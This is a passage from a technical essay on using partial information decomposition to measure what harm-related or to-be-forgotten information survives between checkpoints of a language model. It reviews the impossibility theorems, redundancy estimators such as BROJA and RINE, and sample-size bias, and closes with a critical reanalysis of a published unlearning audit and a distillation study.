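Their proof uses two independent fair bits and their exclusive-or. In terms of checkpoints, suppose B registers only whether a prompt is about weapons, and A registers only whether it asks for step-by-step instructions. Each feature appears in half of all prompts, independently of the other. The target is both whether the prompt is about weapons and whether it has exactly one of the two features.

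We now apply the chain rule, starting with whether the prompt is about weapons. A's reading is independent of this, so the first term is zero. Once we know whether the prompt is about weapons, B's reading provides no further information, so the second term is also zero. The total redundancy is therefore 0 bits.

If we start with the other fact, whether a prompt has exactly one feature, the first term is zero again, because neither checkpoint alone gives any information about it. But for an observer who already knows this fact, each feature determines the other, so both checkpoints reveal whether the prompt is about weapons. They then share one bit, which makes the total 1 bit.

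The two calculations use the same pair of facts in a different order, so relabelling invariance requires them to agree, but they don't. The proof uses non-negativity to fix the individual terms. If no part is negative, redundancy lies between zero and the smaller of the two mutual informations, which makes the first three terms zero. Redundancy is also at least the sum of the two mutual informations minus the joint information, which for the last term is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 bit.

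The same conflict arises without an exclusive-or. In the violence-and-fraud case, half of all prompts are harmless, B flags the quarter that concern violence, and A flags the quarter that concern fraud. An auditor can ask first whether each prompt concerns violence and then whether it is harmful. The flags share 0.123 bits about the first question, because a prompt that A flags cannot concern violence. They share nothing about the second, because all prompts about violence are harmful and B flags none of the others, so the total is 0.123 bits.

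Suppose the auditor asks the questions in the opposite order. Among harmful prompts, either flag alone determines whether the prompt concerns violence, so the second question contributes one bit on half of all prompts, or 0.5 bits. The total is therefore at least 0.5 bits, whatever the first question contributes. Any measure with non-negative parts has this discrepancy. Under BROJA, the first question contributes 0.311 bits, which brings the sum to 0.811, but applying BROJA once to the full three-way target gives only 0.123 bits. Adding up the steps in this order would overstate what the model retained by a factor of more than six.

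Liardi and colleagues prove a closely related theorem, in which the chain rule conflicts with symmetry, self-redundancy and monotonicity alone (they take for granted that the order of the target's components is irrelevant). They explain the conflict by noting that learning part of the target can change what the sources have in common, either by turning two independent sources into copies of each other or by making one of them useless. Mutual information doesn't have this problem because it involves only one source.

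Any two of Matthias and colleagues' three properties can hold together. Williams and Beer's I_min satisfies non-negativity and relabelling invariance, and shared exclusions satisfies the chain rule and relabelling invariance. The team also constructed a measure that satisfies non-negativity and the chain rule, but its results depend on the order of the target's components.

Matthias and colleagues show that even if non-negativity is not required in general, a relabelling-invariant measure with the chain rule must violate one of two much weaker requirements. The first is that a source with no information about the target shares none. The second is that two sources that each determine the target share all the information about it. Shared exclusions and the pointwise measure of Finn and Lizier, the two established measures with the chain rule, both violate the first.

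Finn and Lizier's measure has a consequence that is hard to accept in an audit. If B determines a one-bit target and training reduces A to unrelated noise, the measure still gives one bit of redundancy, so the decomposition shows the signal as fully retained even though the model has lost all of it.

Shared exclusions has a similar oddity, but Matthias and colleagues offer a reasonable explanation for it. When the target is the exclusive-or of two fair bits, the redundancy is −0.585 bits, although neither bit alone gives any information about the target. Suppose both bits are 0, so the target is also 0. Two observers who each see one bit both know that at least one of the bits is 0. This leaves three equally likely combinations, and the target is 0 in only one of them, so their shared knowledge lowers the probability of the true target value from 1/2 to 1/3. This explanation concerns what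 two observers know in common, but a developer usually wants to know whether a signal survived.

### Three versions of a model

Developers often have more than two checkpoints, such as a base model, an instruction-tuned version and a safety-trained version. The decomposition has 4 parts for two checkpoints, 18 for three and 166 for four, but the number of measurable totals grows only from 3 to 7 to 15. A redundancy measure therefore has to supply one missing number for two checkpoints, 11 for three and 151 for four.

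Many of the new parts are hard to relate to training. For example, one of the 18 is the information available from the safety-trained version by itself and from the other two versions only in combination.

*Reconsidering unique information* (Rauh, Bertschinger and colleagues, 2014) proved the first major impossibility theorem for this setting. For three sources, no measure that satisfies Williams and Beer's axioms can have both non-negativity and the identity property. Suppose that the base model encodes whether a prompt is about weapons, the instruction-tuned version encodes whether it asks for instructions, and the safety-trained version encodes whether exactly one of these is true. The target consists of all three facts, but it contains only two bits because any two of the facts determine the third.

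Each pair of versions carries two independent facts, and the target is a relabelling of them. By the identity property, no pair shares any information, so by monotonicity the three versions share none. But the one bit in each version is also available from the other two combined, and by the identity property each of these three overlaps is one bit. These parts add up to three bits, but the total is only two, so the part for information that any two versions provide together must be −1 bit or lower. This contradicts non-negativity.

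Matthias and colleagues strengthened this theorem by showing that it needs the identity property only for independent sources and doesn't need monotonicity. They also showed that Rauh and colleagues had relied on relabelling invariance without stating it. The theorem holds for three or more sources. It does not apply to two, where BROJA satisfies non-negativity, the identity property and relabelling invariance together. The conflict therefore affects a decomposition over three or more heads or layers at once, but not a comparison of one model before and after training, or a within-checkpoint decomposition that takes attention heads two at a time, like that of Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues.

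Lyu, Clark and Raviv (2025), in *The Whole Is Less than the Sum of Parts*, argue that the trouble goes beyond a poor choice of axioms. They compare the three-version system just described with a larger one built from three separate triples of facts. In each triple, the third fact is the exclusive-or of the other two, and each version registers one fact from every triple. The target consists of three facts, one from each triple and each registered by a different version, so it contains three independent bits.

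In both systems, each version provides one bit about the target that the other two together also provide. According to Lyu and colleagues, the two systems therefore have the same parts, three of one bit each and the rest zero. But the total is 2 bits in the first system and 3 in the second. If they are right, adding up a fixed selection of parts cannot give the correct total in both. Their later paper on multivariate decomposition extends the claim to any function of the parts.

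This theorem seems to depend on an assumption that Lyu and colleagues do not state, that no part is negative. Liardi and colleagues noticed that a related proof by the same group also needs this assumption. If negative parts are allowed, the first system has a further part of −1 bit, as in Rauh and colleagues' proof, and the second does not. The parts then differ between the systems, and in each system they add up to the right total.

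*Structural Impossibility of Antichain-Lattice Partial Information Decomposition* (Lyu, Clark and Raviv, 2026) addresses the general problem without the axioms. It considers only systems where each bit of the target is either fully available or completely unavailable to any group of sources, so the values of the parts seem obvious without a formula. It argues that PID can't record that an exclusive-or ties three bits together, because PID sorts information only by which groups can recover it. The −1 bit records this tie, but only as a correction to the sum, and doesn't correspond to information that any version of the model gained or lost.

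With three checkpoints, it is safer to stay with two sources. Rauh and colleagues note that BROJA still works when several variables are combined into one source. The base and instruction-tuned versions could form one source and the safety-trained version the other. The unique information of the safety-trained version is then what safety training added to what the two earlier versions had together. Rauh and colleagues prove that adding another earlier version to the combined source never increases this amount.

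### Choosing a measure, or doing without one

Liardi and colleagues checked 19 measures against the properties researchers have proposed. The table gives their results for six measures that a checkpoint study might use. All six satisfy symmetry, self-redundancy and relabelling invariance.

| Measure | Non-negative parts, two checkpoints | Monotonicity | Identity for independent sources | Chain rule | Continuity | Three or more checkpoints |
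|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMI | yes | yes | no | no | yes | parts stay non-negative |
| I_min | yes | yes | no | no | yes | parts stay non-negative |
| BROJA | yes | yes | yes | no | yes | undefined |
| Blackwell order | no, if the parts must add up | yes | yes | no | no | some parts can be negative |
| Common change in surprisal | no | no | yes | no | no | some parts can be negative |
| Shared exclusions | no | no | no | yes | yes | some parts can be negative |

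(Continuity means that small changes in the probabilities produce only small changes in redundancy.)

The team also used an automated theorem prover to check how many of these properties can hold together. For two sources, the chain rule is the only property on the team's list that known theorems exclude once a measure satisfies Williams and Beer's axioms. No known theorem rules out a measure with all of the other 19, but no existing measure has them all. BROJA comes closest, with 16. With more than two sources, the axioms exclude more combinations. For instance, a measure that satisfies them and is invariant under relabelling can't have both non-negativity and the identity property.

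MMI and BROJA can disagree about the same two checkpoints because MMI compares amounts of information, while BROJA compares what each source is useful for. The impossibility theorems do not explain this disagreement, since both measures satisfy the basic axioms and lack the chain rule. A researcher can settle it by deciding what "retained" should mean in the study.

The first of two responses to the theorems is to choose a measure that suits the question. Liardi and colleagues distinguish two ways of thinking about sources, either as contributors that jointly produce the target or as partial and possibly overlapping observations of it. Checkpoints fit the second description, because a prompt is harmful or harmless before either model reads it. BROJA is a reasonable choice for a developer who wants to know what someone could still detect from A, since non-negative parts matter more there than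 the chain rule. Shared exclusions is the better candidate for a developer who wants to break a result down into categories and add the pieces up again, though its parts can be negative.

Most studies can work around the loss of the chain rule by putting all the categories of harm into one target and decomposing it once, instead of adding up results for separate categories. Rauh and colleagues also prove that BROJA's unique information never decreases when the target becomes more detailed. A loss measured with BROJA for "harmful or not" is therefore a lower limit on the loss for any finer set of categories that includes this distinction. BROJA's redundancy, however, can decrease, as it does in the violence-and-fraud case.

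The second response is to avoid PID. *On the Structure of Information* (2024) attributes the disagreement between measures to an assumption of path independence, roughly that the result should not depend on the order of the steps. According to the paper, no approach can satisfy this assumption exactly, so each one shifts the error into redundancy or synergy slightly differently. Matthias and colleagues consider abandoning PID for such reasons understandable but premature. They point out that networks can learn well from training objectives built from PID quantities, even when the interpretation of those quantities is disputed. This supports using PID in an audit less strongly than using it in training, because a training objective only has to produce a good network, whereas a figure for lost information has to measure the information that was lost.

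Without PID, a researcher still has the three totals and the limits they set on the loss, which are sometimes enough. If B adds nothing to A, so that I(Y; B | A) = 0, the loss is zero under every measure with non-negative parts. But for the three-way target in the violence-and-fraud case, the limits are 0 and 0.689 bits, so the researcher can't tell from the totals alone whether training kept the original signal or replaced it.

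## What can be estimated from the activations of real networks

The toy cases so far used binary flags with exact probabilities. A real checkpoint produces thousands of numbers for every prompt, and a researcher may have only a few hundred labelled prompts. A more basic problem is that, for real language models, we probably know the exact decomposition in advance, and it shows no change.

### Activations that identify the prompt

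Suppose that no two prompts produce the same activations in B, and that the same is true of A. Someone with unlimited computing power could then work out the prompt from B's activations and run it through A, or do the reverse. Each representation is therefore a reversible relabelling of the other. Relabelling invariance allows us to replace A with B in the redundancy, and a source shares everything it has with an exact copy of itself:

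Red(B, A; Y) = Red(B, B; Y) = I(Y; B)

This argument applies to all but a few measures, since Liardi and colleagues count self-redundancy and the rule about copies among the core properties of PID. If the prompt determines whether it is harmful, and half of all prompts are harmful, the decomposition gives one bit of redundancy and no unique or synergistic information, whatever the training did.

Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, prove that the premise holds for decoder-only transformers, the usual design for language models. For two different prompts, they treat the squared distance between the last-token activations as a function of the model's weights. If the model's components are smooth enough, this function is either zero for all weights or zero only on a set of weights with no volume. They rule out the first case by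 constructing weights that give the two prompts different activations. Randomly chosen starting weights have zero probability of falling in the exceptional set, and gradient descent cannot move them into it in any finite number of steps. Fine-tuning by gradient descent only adds more steps, so the result should cover A as well as B.

The team also searched for exceptions by comparing the last-token activations of 100,000 prompts, about five billion pairs. They counted two activations as identical if they were within 0.000001 of each other, and found no identical pairs in any model or layer they tested. In Llama-3.1-8B, the closest pair was 0.001 apart in the first layer and 0.620 apart in the last. Their inversion algorithm recovered 100 prompts of 20 tokens each from GPT-2 Small without a mistake. However, it needs the activations at every token position, and the team leaves an efficient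 method that uses only the last token's activations to future work.

The theorem fails for a model built to give two words the same embedding. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) also points out that transformers are invertible only for real inputs such as text, not for arbitrary numerical inputs. Neither exception applies to a checkpoint study, which uses ordinary prompts and weights.

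A similar difficulty arose in the late 2010s, when researchers disagreed about whether networks compress information about their inputs during training. *Adaptive Estimators Show Information Compression in Deep Neural Networks* (2019) argued that they do. But if a deterministic network's activations identify every input, the true amount of information about the input cannot fall, so any fall in the estimate depends partly on how the researcher grouped or blurred the activations. The fall can still reflect a real change in the network, such as activations for similar inputs moving closer together, but its size depends on the method.

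The same applies to safety training. Nikolaou and colleagues conclude that missing information is not the reason a probe fails. A researcher who calls information "lost" therefore has to choose a weaker definition than lost in principle.

### Limiting what counts as information

One option is to count only usable information, the information that probes of a chosen kind can extract. Kleinman, Achille and colleagues (2021), in *Redundant Information Neural Estimation*, define it by replacing the true remaining uncertainty with the loss of the best probe f in a family V:

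I_V(Y; B) = H(Y) − min over f in V of the average of −log₂ f(y | b)

Usable information equals ordinary mutual information if V contains every possible probe, but can be much less if V contains only linear probes. Encrypting a message leaves its mutual information with the original unchanged, but reduces the usable information for any probe that cannot decrypt it. Training can likewise increase or reduce usable information by making information easier or harder for the probes to read.

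The choice of probe family also determines which changes count as a loss. A linear probe can absorb any reversible linear change, so usable information for linear probes stays the same when training only rotates the activations. Tsatsos found that chat training does this. A nonlinear scrambling, however, can register as a loss. Under BROJA, summarising B's activations can never raise B's unique information. Usable information lacks this guarantee, because a summary that decrypts something can raise it.

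A second option is to add random noise to the activations, which measures the information that would survive a disturbance of a given size. In the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B, noise of length below 0.31, half the smallest distance between two prompts' activations in the test, would leave each of the 100,000 prompts identifiable. In the first layer, the corresponding limit is 0.0005, so noise that erases nothing in the last layer can erase a great deal in the first. The result also depends on the scale of the activations. If training only doubled every activation, the same noise would erase less, and the model would seem to have gained information.

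The third option is to discretise, which replaces the activations with a small number of levels. A researcher has to compress each representation first, for example to the score of a single probe, and then divide that score into levels. Discretising each activation separately leaves too many possible patterns. Llama-3-8B has 4,096 activations per token at each layer, so recording only whether each one is high or low still allows 2^4096 patterns, far more than are needed to tell all the prompts apart. Lower precision in the weights does not solve the problem either, since Nikolaou and colleagues found no collisions in models with four bits per weight.

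The decomposition then describes the two summaries. Each summary carries at most as much information about harm as the full representation, but the estimates of unique information can be too high or too low. If the summary of A omits a signal that A still has, the signal will seem unique to B and therefore lost.

The fourth option is to assume that the target and the activations follow a joint Gaussian distribution, which means and covariances describe completely. For a single-number target, the mutual information is then

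I(Y; B) = −½ log₂(1 − v)

where v is the share of the target's variance that a linear regression on B explains. In the example of the two imperfect flags, either flag alone explains a third of the variance and the two together explain half. The formula gives 0.292 bits for each checkpoint, close to the true 0.311, and exactly the true 0.5 bits for both.

The decomposition is much less accurate than these totals suggest. When the target is a single Gaussian number, BROJA reduces to MMI, so it hides the exchange of misses for false alarms. In *Sampling bias corrections for discrete and Gaussian partial information decompositions*, Lorenz, Engel and colleagues (2026) warn that when the target is discrete, Gaussian PID can show synergy or redundancy that clearly isn't there. They recommend discrete PID for such targets, which include "harmful or not".

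### Two probes that have to agree

Kleinman and colleagues turned usable information into a method for measuring redundancy, the Redundant Information Neural Estimator (RINE). For two checkpoints, it works as follows:

1. Train one probe on B's activations and another on A's. Each gives a probability for every value of the target.
2. Average the two probes' prediction losses.
3. Add a penalty for disagreement. This is the average absolute difference between the two sets of probabilities for the same prompt, multiplied by a weight β.
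4. Start with a small β and raise it gradually, while training both probes to minimise the total.
5. Take the average prediction loss at the end, without the penalty, and subtract it from H(Y). The result is the estimated redundancy.

Increasing the penalty weight β gradually matters because a large penalty at the start can push both probes towards a constant guess, which satisfies the agreement condition but predicts nothing. Kleinman and colleagues usually raised β to 50.

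When β is zero, each probe ignores the other, and the result is the average of the two checkpoints' usable information. As β grows without limit, the probes must give identical predictions on every prompt, so an observer could compute their shared prediction from either checkpoint alone. Kleinman and colleagues prove that, if the family contains every deterministic function, the result equals the exact common-variable measure. That measure is closely related to Gács–Körner common information, which is based on the largest variable that is a function of both sources. *Gacs-Korner Common Information Variational Autoencoder* (2022) proposes a neural estimator for Gács–Körner common information because there was no known efficient way to compute it for high-dimensional data.

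For the two flags, the agreement condition forces both probes to give every prompt a 50% chance of harm, so the redundancy is zero, as it was under the exact common-variable measure.

It takes very little pressure to reach this point. With the loss in natural-log units, solving the minimisation for the two flags gives these results:

| Weight β | Estimated redundancy (bits) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.311 |
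| 0.3 | 0.224 |
| 0.4 | 0.102 |
| 0.5 or more | 0 |

Kleinman and colleagues saw the same collapse on a standard test in which the target is 1 only if two random bits are both 1. Their estimate was 0.318 bits without a penalty and 0.007 bits with β = 15.

Sometimes a moderate penalty is better than an unlimited one. In Griffith and Ho's example of two sources that almost always agree, the exact measure gives zero, but RINE with β at 15 gives 0.984 bits. This is because one disagreement in a thousand adds only 0.03 to the loss, while a constant guess would add about 0.69. Kleinman and colleagues count this as a success, and for most purposes it is, but the practical estimate therefore differs from the measure in their proof. *Partial information decomposition* (2024) also relaxes a strict measure, Blackwell redundancy, and the relaxed version no longer jumps when the probabilities change slightly.

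A penalty that is too weak has the opposite effect. For the two-bit copy, the estimate was 0.809 bits at β = 5 and 0.006 bits at β = 15. If a study reports only one value of β, readers can't tell whether its estimate would still change with a stronger penalty.

The estimate depends even more on the family of probes. For real models, a sufficiently powerful pair of probes could reconstruct the prompt from either checkpoint and agree perfectly, so all of the information would be redundant. Linear probes might find hardly any agreement in the same activations. A RINE estimate therefore means little unless the researcher also reports which probes produced it.

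Kleinman and colleagues tested RINE on image classification, where the true redundancy is unknown, and found that the estimate rose as two crops of the same picture overlapped more. In a synthetic test, adding inputs unrelated to the target left the estimate almost unchanged but lowered the cosine similarity between the sources. This insensitivity to unrelated inputs is useful for comparing checkpoints, since most of what a language model's activations encode has nothing to do with harm. But RINE estimates only the amount of shared information and doesn't identify which features the checkpoints share.

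### From too little redundancy to too much loss

RINE estimates redundancy, and the other parts follow by subtraction. If its estimate is too low by ε bits and the three totals are correct, the errors are:

Estimated Uni_B = I(Y; B) − (Red − ε) = Uni_B + ε

Estimated Uni_A = I(Y; A) − (Red − ε) = Uni_A + ε

Estimated Syn = Syn − ε

The parts still add up, so checking the totals doesn't reveal the mistake. For the two flags, RINE's limit gives a loss of 0.311 bits, which is all the information B had, while BROJA gives a loss of 0.189 bits.

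To audit unlearning, Goel and colleagues trained two logistic-regression probes, a linear family, on the final layers of the base model and the unlearned one. They argue that RINE gives a lower bound on the true redundancy, so a high value is an "undeniable red flag" that information remains. This argument holds if the penalty is strong enough. But underestimating the information that remains means overestimating how much was removed, which makes the unlearning look more successful than it was.

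In practice, a probe also estimates the total I(Y; B), and it may underestimate it. Subtracting one underestimate from another gives no bound in either direction. The estimates can be checked, because the redundancy and B's unique information must add up to I(Y; B), which depends only on the base model and so should be the same for every unlearning method. For Llama, Goel and colleagues' figures give sums from 0.63 to 0.89 bits across five methods, so at least one sum is wrong by 0.13 bits or more.

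Overfitting can instead inflate the redundancy estimate. A linear probe on 4,096 activations has more weights than there are prompts in a set of 600. Unless the prompts' activation vectors are linearly dependent, the probe can fit any labels, including random ones. Two such probes can fit the same random labels and agree perfectly, which gives a full bit of redundancy where none exists. A study should therefore measure both prediction loss and disagreement on held-out prompts, where probes that agreed in training may disagree.

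BROJA can also be estimated directly. Xiu, Luo and Nakayama (2026) adapted an estimator called BATCH to do this in *A Comprehensive Information-Decomposition Analysis of Large Vision-Language Models*. Neural networks represent a joint distribution of the two sources and the target, and an iterative procedure adjusts it to preserve each source's relationship with the target. The target must have a finite number of values, which suits a harm label. Xiu and colleagues used between 2,000 and about 4,300 questions per dataset, three quarters of them to train the networks. Their sources were a model's image and text embeddings, so we don't yet know how well the estimator works on two checkpoints of one model. It would at least avoid the exact agreement that drives RINE's estimate to zero for the two flags.

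### Too few prompts

A researcher who discretises the activations can compute BROJA or MMI directly from a table of counts. But in a small sample, even if neither checkpoint carried any information about harm, some combinations of readings would occur more often with harmful prompts by chance, and the calculation would count this as information. Averaging over more pairs of checkpoints would not remove this error, because it is nearly always upward.

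Lorenz and colleagues measured this bias in simulations with known answers. In the main discrete version, two simulated neurons responded to four stimuli. Each neuron's spike count was the sum of its own random process and one shared by both neurons, so the team could calculate the true probabilities and vary the synergy and redundancy. They drew samples of different sizes, sorted the counts into levels, computed the decomposition without correction, and averaged the error over 100 repetitions. They used BROJA for most tests and confirmed the results with I_min and MMI.

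Synergy was far more biased than redundancy. If the target has S values, each source has R levels and there are N samples, the two biases grow as follows:

Synergy bias: in proportion to S × R² / N

Redundancy bias: at most in proportion to S × R / N

Estimating synergy requires a larger table of frequencies than estimating redundancy under these measures. Synergy depends on how often each pair of readings occurs with each target value, which requires S × R² frequencies. Redundancy depends only on how each source relates to the target on its own, which requires S × R frequencies for each source.

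In a checkpoint study with 600 prompts, a yes-or-no target and eight levels per checkpoint, a standard approximation predicts estimates of about 0.008 bits for each checkpoint and 0.076 bits for the pair, even if neither checkpoint carries any information about harm. Under MMI, these errors produce roughly 0.008 bits of redundancy and 0.067 bits of synergy, about eight times as much. The bias in the unique information usually lies between the biases in redundancy and synergy.

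Lorenz and colleagues applied their corrections to three sets of neural recordings and found that the bias in synergy was about 60%, 200% and 800% of the corrected value, while redundancy hardly changed. In two of the three, synergy was larger than redundancy before correction and smaller after it. A large synergy estimate for two checkpoints can therefore come from a small sample as well as from a formula that overstates retention.

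The team's correction for discrete data combines two methods. The first recomputes the decomposition on halves and quarters of the data, fits a curve to the results as a function of sample size, and extends the curve to an infinite sample. The second randomly reassigns the target values, which destroys any real relationship, and subtracts the information that still appears in the result. Within the recommended sample sizes, the first method tends to leave synergy slightly too high and the second slightly too low, so a weighted average of the two is more accurate than either. For Gaussian data, the team replaces the first method with one that draws new samples from the fitted distribution.

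With these corrections, Lorenz and colleagues recommend sample sizes of at least:

Discrete: N > 4 × S × R²

Gaussian: N > 12 × d

Here d is the number of dimensions in each source and in the target. The corrections have not been tested systematically on other measures. The explanation for the uneven bias also assumes that redundancy depends only on each source's relationship with the target, so it does not apply to shared exclusions or common change in surprisal.

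### What the sample sizes mean for thousands of activations

With 600 prompts and a yes-or-no target, the discrete rule allows at most eight levels per checkpoint. The limit falls to seven for a three-way target (harmless, violence or fraud) and to two for a target with 20 categories of harm. The detailed targets that can reveal a replaced signal therefore require more prompts.

The rule requires too many prompts for the activations to be used directly. Recording only ten activations from each checkpoint as high or low would give 1,024 possible patterns per checkpoint, and the rule would require about 8.4 million prompts. For all 4,096 activations, the required number of prompts would have more than 2,400 digits.

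The Gaussian rule requires fewer prompts, about 49,000 for 4,096 dimensions. That is feasible for ordinary text, but a set like AdvBench has only a few hundred prompts. Applying the rule to thousands of dimensions is also a large extrapolation, because the main simulations used 20. With only 600 prompts, the covariance matrix of the two full representations has a determinant of zero, so the standard formulas fail. A researcher would have to reduce each checkpoint's representation to fewer than 50 dimensions, and would still face the problems with a yes-or-no target.

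For a small set of prompts, the most practical option is therefore to compress the activations with a probe, divide the probe's scores into a few levels and apply a bias-corrected discrete decomposition. Lorenz and colleagues tried a version of this on groups of ten neurons, using a support vector machine (a standard classifier) to reduce each group's activity before discretising it. The corrections worked even with few trials, but they say the best way to combine PID with such compression is still unknown.

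AdvBench's 520 harmful prompts would barely be enough. A researcher could train the probes on half of them and an equal number of harmless prompts, then use the other half and as many new harmless prompts for the decomposition. The decomposition would then have 520 prompts, slightly more than the 512 that eight levels require. The result would describe one probe's score from each checkpoint, so a signal that the probe could no longer detect after fine-tuning would count as lost even if another probe could still find it.

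## Direct comparisons of two versions of a model

Two published studies have decomposed the information in pairs of trained networks. Goel and colleagues compared language models before and after unlearning, training meant to remove the influence of particular data. Dissanayake and colleagues compared a teacher network with a student that learned from it. Neither study concerns safety training, but a safety study would need the same design as the unlearning study, in which the two sources are the same model before and after a round of training.

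### The unlearning audit

Privacy laws such as the EU's GDPR can oblige a developer to delete a person's data, and the surest way to remove it from a model is to retrain without it. Retraining a large language model costs too much, so developers use cheaper methods that adjust the existing weights. A model may then stop producing the forgotten text while its activations still reflect it. Goel and colleagues call this shallow unlearning, and their linear probes could still identify the forgotten data from Llama's activations after every unlearning method they tried.

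In the audit, B is a model fine-tuned on a whole dataset and A is the same model after unlearning. The target is whether a prompt belongs to the forget set, the part of the data that the model should forget. The team took both models' final-layer activations for each prompt and estimated the redundancy with RINE, using two linear probes that have to agree. They call the redundant information "residual knowledge" and the information unique to B "unlearned knowledge".

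They used two benchmarks. TOFU contains profiles of 200 invented authors, and MUSE contains BBC news articles and material about Harry Potter. The main models were Llama (8 billion parameters), Gemma (9 billion) and Qwen (7 billion). The five unlearning methods work as follows:

- Gradient ascent trains the model to predict the forget set worse.
- Gradient difference does the same, but also trains the model to keep predicting the remaining data.
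- NPO treats the forget set as examples of answers to avoid.
- SimNPO is a variant of NPO.
- RMU disturbs the model's internal activations on the forget set.

These are the results on TOFU, in bits:

| Method | Llama: unique to B | Llama: redundant | Gemma: unique to B | Gemma: redundant | Qwen: unique to B | Qwen: redundant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.22 | 0.41 | 0.18 | 0.39 | 0.25 | 0.45 |
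| Gradient difference | 0.35 | 0.32 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.36 | 0.34 |
| NPO | 0.48 | 0.26 | 0.46 | 0.23 | 0.50 | 0.28 |
| SimNPO | 0.67 | 0.14 | 0.61 | 0.13 | 0.69 | 0.16 |
| RMU | 0.81 | 0.08 | 0.78 | 0.07 | 0.84 | 0.09 |
| Retrained without the forget set | not reported | 0.002 | not reported | 0.003 | not reported | 0.002 |

The methods rank in the same order by residual information for all three models. This order can differ from the ranking by forget quality, a standard score for how closely an unlearned model's outputs match those of a retrained one. On Gemma, RMU leaves the least residual information, but its forget quality is only 0.56, compared with 0.73 for NPO and SimNPO.

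Residual information also predicted how easily forgotten material could return. Goel and colleagues report correlations between 0.45 and 0.71 across three model families and two tests. A rival score based on the models' outputs had correlations between 0.24 and 0.51, and was lower in every comparison. These figures come from models of up to 7 billion parameters, which excludes two of the three models in the table. The paper does not give the number of models behind each correlation.

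It is less clear that the decomposition itself contributed to the result. The redundancy cannot exceed I(Y; A), the information about membership that the unlearned model carries on its own. If unlearning added no new information about membership, the redundancy equals I(Y; A), and an ordinary probe on the unlearned model would give the same score. The team did not compare its score with such a probe. The correlations therefore give good support for examining activations as well as outputs, but less for using PID.

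The same question arises for the filter that the team built from the two probes. For each question put to the model, the filter multiplies the probes' average probability of membership by their agreement:

Risk = ½ (p_B + p_A) × (1 − |p_B − p_A|)

If the risk is high, the model declines to answer. On Llama after RMU, this raised forget quality from 0.72 to 0.83 and lowered general ability from 0.51 to 0.49. A filter based on the model's uncertainty about its next word raised forget quality only to 0.77. But in the paper's three worked examples, the unlearned model's probe gives 0.12 for a question about retained data, 0.17 for one about successfully forgotten data and 0.85 for one about data that left a trace, so that probe could have identified the risky question without B.

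### Sums that should be equal

As the previous section noted, B's unique information and the redundancy should add up to the same I(Y; B) for every unlearning method, but for Llama the sums range from 0.63 to 0.89 bits. The other published results have the same problem:

| Model and benchmark | Gradient ascent | Gradient difference | NPO | SimNPO | RMU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, TOFU | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.89 |
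| Gemma 9B, TOFU | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.85 |
| Qwen 7B, TOFU | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.85 | 0.93 |
| Llama 1B, TOFU | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.88 |
| Gemma 2B, TOFU | 0.53 | 0.58 | 0.66 | 0.79 | 0.89 |
| Llama, MUSE | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| Gemma, MUSE | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.82 |
| Qwen, MUSE | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.91 |

The sum rises by 0.21 to 0.36 bits between gradient ascent and RMU in every row, while rounding can account for differences of only about 0.01. Random error would not produce such a regular pattern. A poor estimate of redundancy would not explain it either, because if the unique information were calculated by subtracting redundancy from a fixed total, the error would cancel in the sum. Either the estimate of I(Y; B) changed from one method to the next, or the unique information was calculated another way.

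Goel and colleagues do not explain this or report I(Y; B). The unique information may include synergy, because they write that they derive it from the equation for the joint information, which has a synergy term. If they used what B adds to A, I(Y; B | A), each sum would be too high by the synergy. For RMU on Llama, the synergy would then be at least 0.26 bits, and the audit would overstate what RMU removed by the same amount. Alternatively, the prompts or the balance between the two classes may have differed between methods.

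The team has released its code, so other researchers could compute I(Y; B) once for each model and compare the values. The missing entries for the retrained models would also have allowed this comparison. A retrained Llama shares only 0.002 bits with B, so B's unique information relative to it is almost exactly I(Y; B).

If the redundancy estimates are right and Llama's true total is between 0.63 and 0.89 bits, gradient ascent left between 46% and 65% of the information in place and RMU left between 9% and 13%. The gap between the two methods is much larger than the uncertainty about the total, so their broad ranking is the same across that range. However, the figures for what each method removed are not reliable enough to quote.

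### What membership measures

The near-zero score of the retrained models is hard to explain, although it looks like a good check on the method because a model that never saw the forget set should have nothing to forget. The paper's examples suggest that the probes had to separate forget-set questions from questions about the retained authors. B was trained on both groups in the same way, so a probe on B can tell them apart only by their content, such as the authors' names. A retrained model's prompts contain the same names, and the model was trained on the retained authors but not the others, which should make the two groups easier to separate.

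Testing the probes on authors they had never seen would not resolve this, because the probe on B would then have nothing to base its predictions on and should also have scored close to zero. A redundancy of 0.002 bits is therefore puzzling either way, and the paper does not discuss it.

Membership describes where a prompt came from, not what the model remembers about it. An unlearning method could even make membership easier to detect, by producing unusual activations for exactly the prompts it was meant to affect. It might be better to test for the facts themselves, for instance by checking whether the activations for a question about an invented author still reveal that author's birthplace.

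The theoretical argument for the audit has a related weakness. Goel and colleagues argue that after successful unlearning, neither model's representation should be Blackwell sufficient for the other, meaning that nobody could imitate either one by adding noise to the other. But if A carries no information about membership, anyone can imitate it by ignoring B and drawing at random, so perfect unlearning would fail this condition.

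The audit is also limited to one redundancy measure and one layer. The team does not report the synergy or the information unique to the unlearned model. It also does not report the weight of the penalty for disagreement between the probes, which can change a RINE estimate considerably. The team says that locating the residual information in the network was outside the audit's scope, and suggests auditing layer by layer or head by head in later work.

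### A teacher and a student

Dissanayake and colleagues used the same equations to study knowledge distillation. Their sources were the representations of a teacher network, T, and a student network, S, and the target was the class of an image. They define the knowledge still to distil as the teacher's unique information and the transferred knowledge as the redundancy, both under BROJA. They note that these two quantities must always add up to the same total, because the teacher does not change while the student trains. The unlearning figures do not meet this condition.

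They preferred unique information because conditional mutual information also includes synergy, as their exclusive-or example in the first section showed. If the unlearning audit did use I(Y; B | A), it substituted conditional mutual information for unique information, so its result includes any synergy.

Their main theorem assumes that the teacher's representation has two components: Z, which contains all of the teacher's information about the task, and G, which contains none. The student has limited capacity, so its representation can have at most the entropy of the larger component. Many distillation methods train the student to maximise I(T; S), its mutual information with the teacher. Copying either component exactly gives mutual information equal to that component's entropy, so copying the larger one maximises I(T; S), even if it is G.

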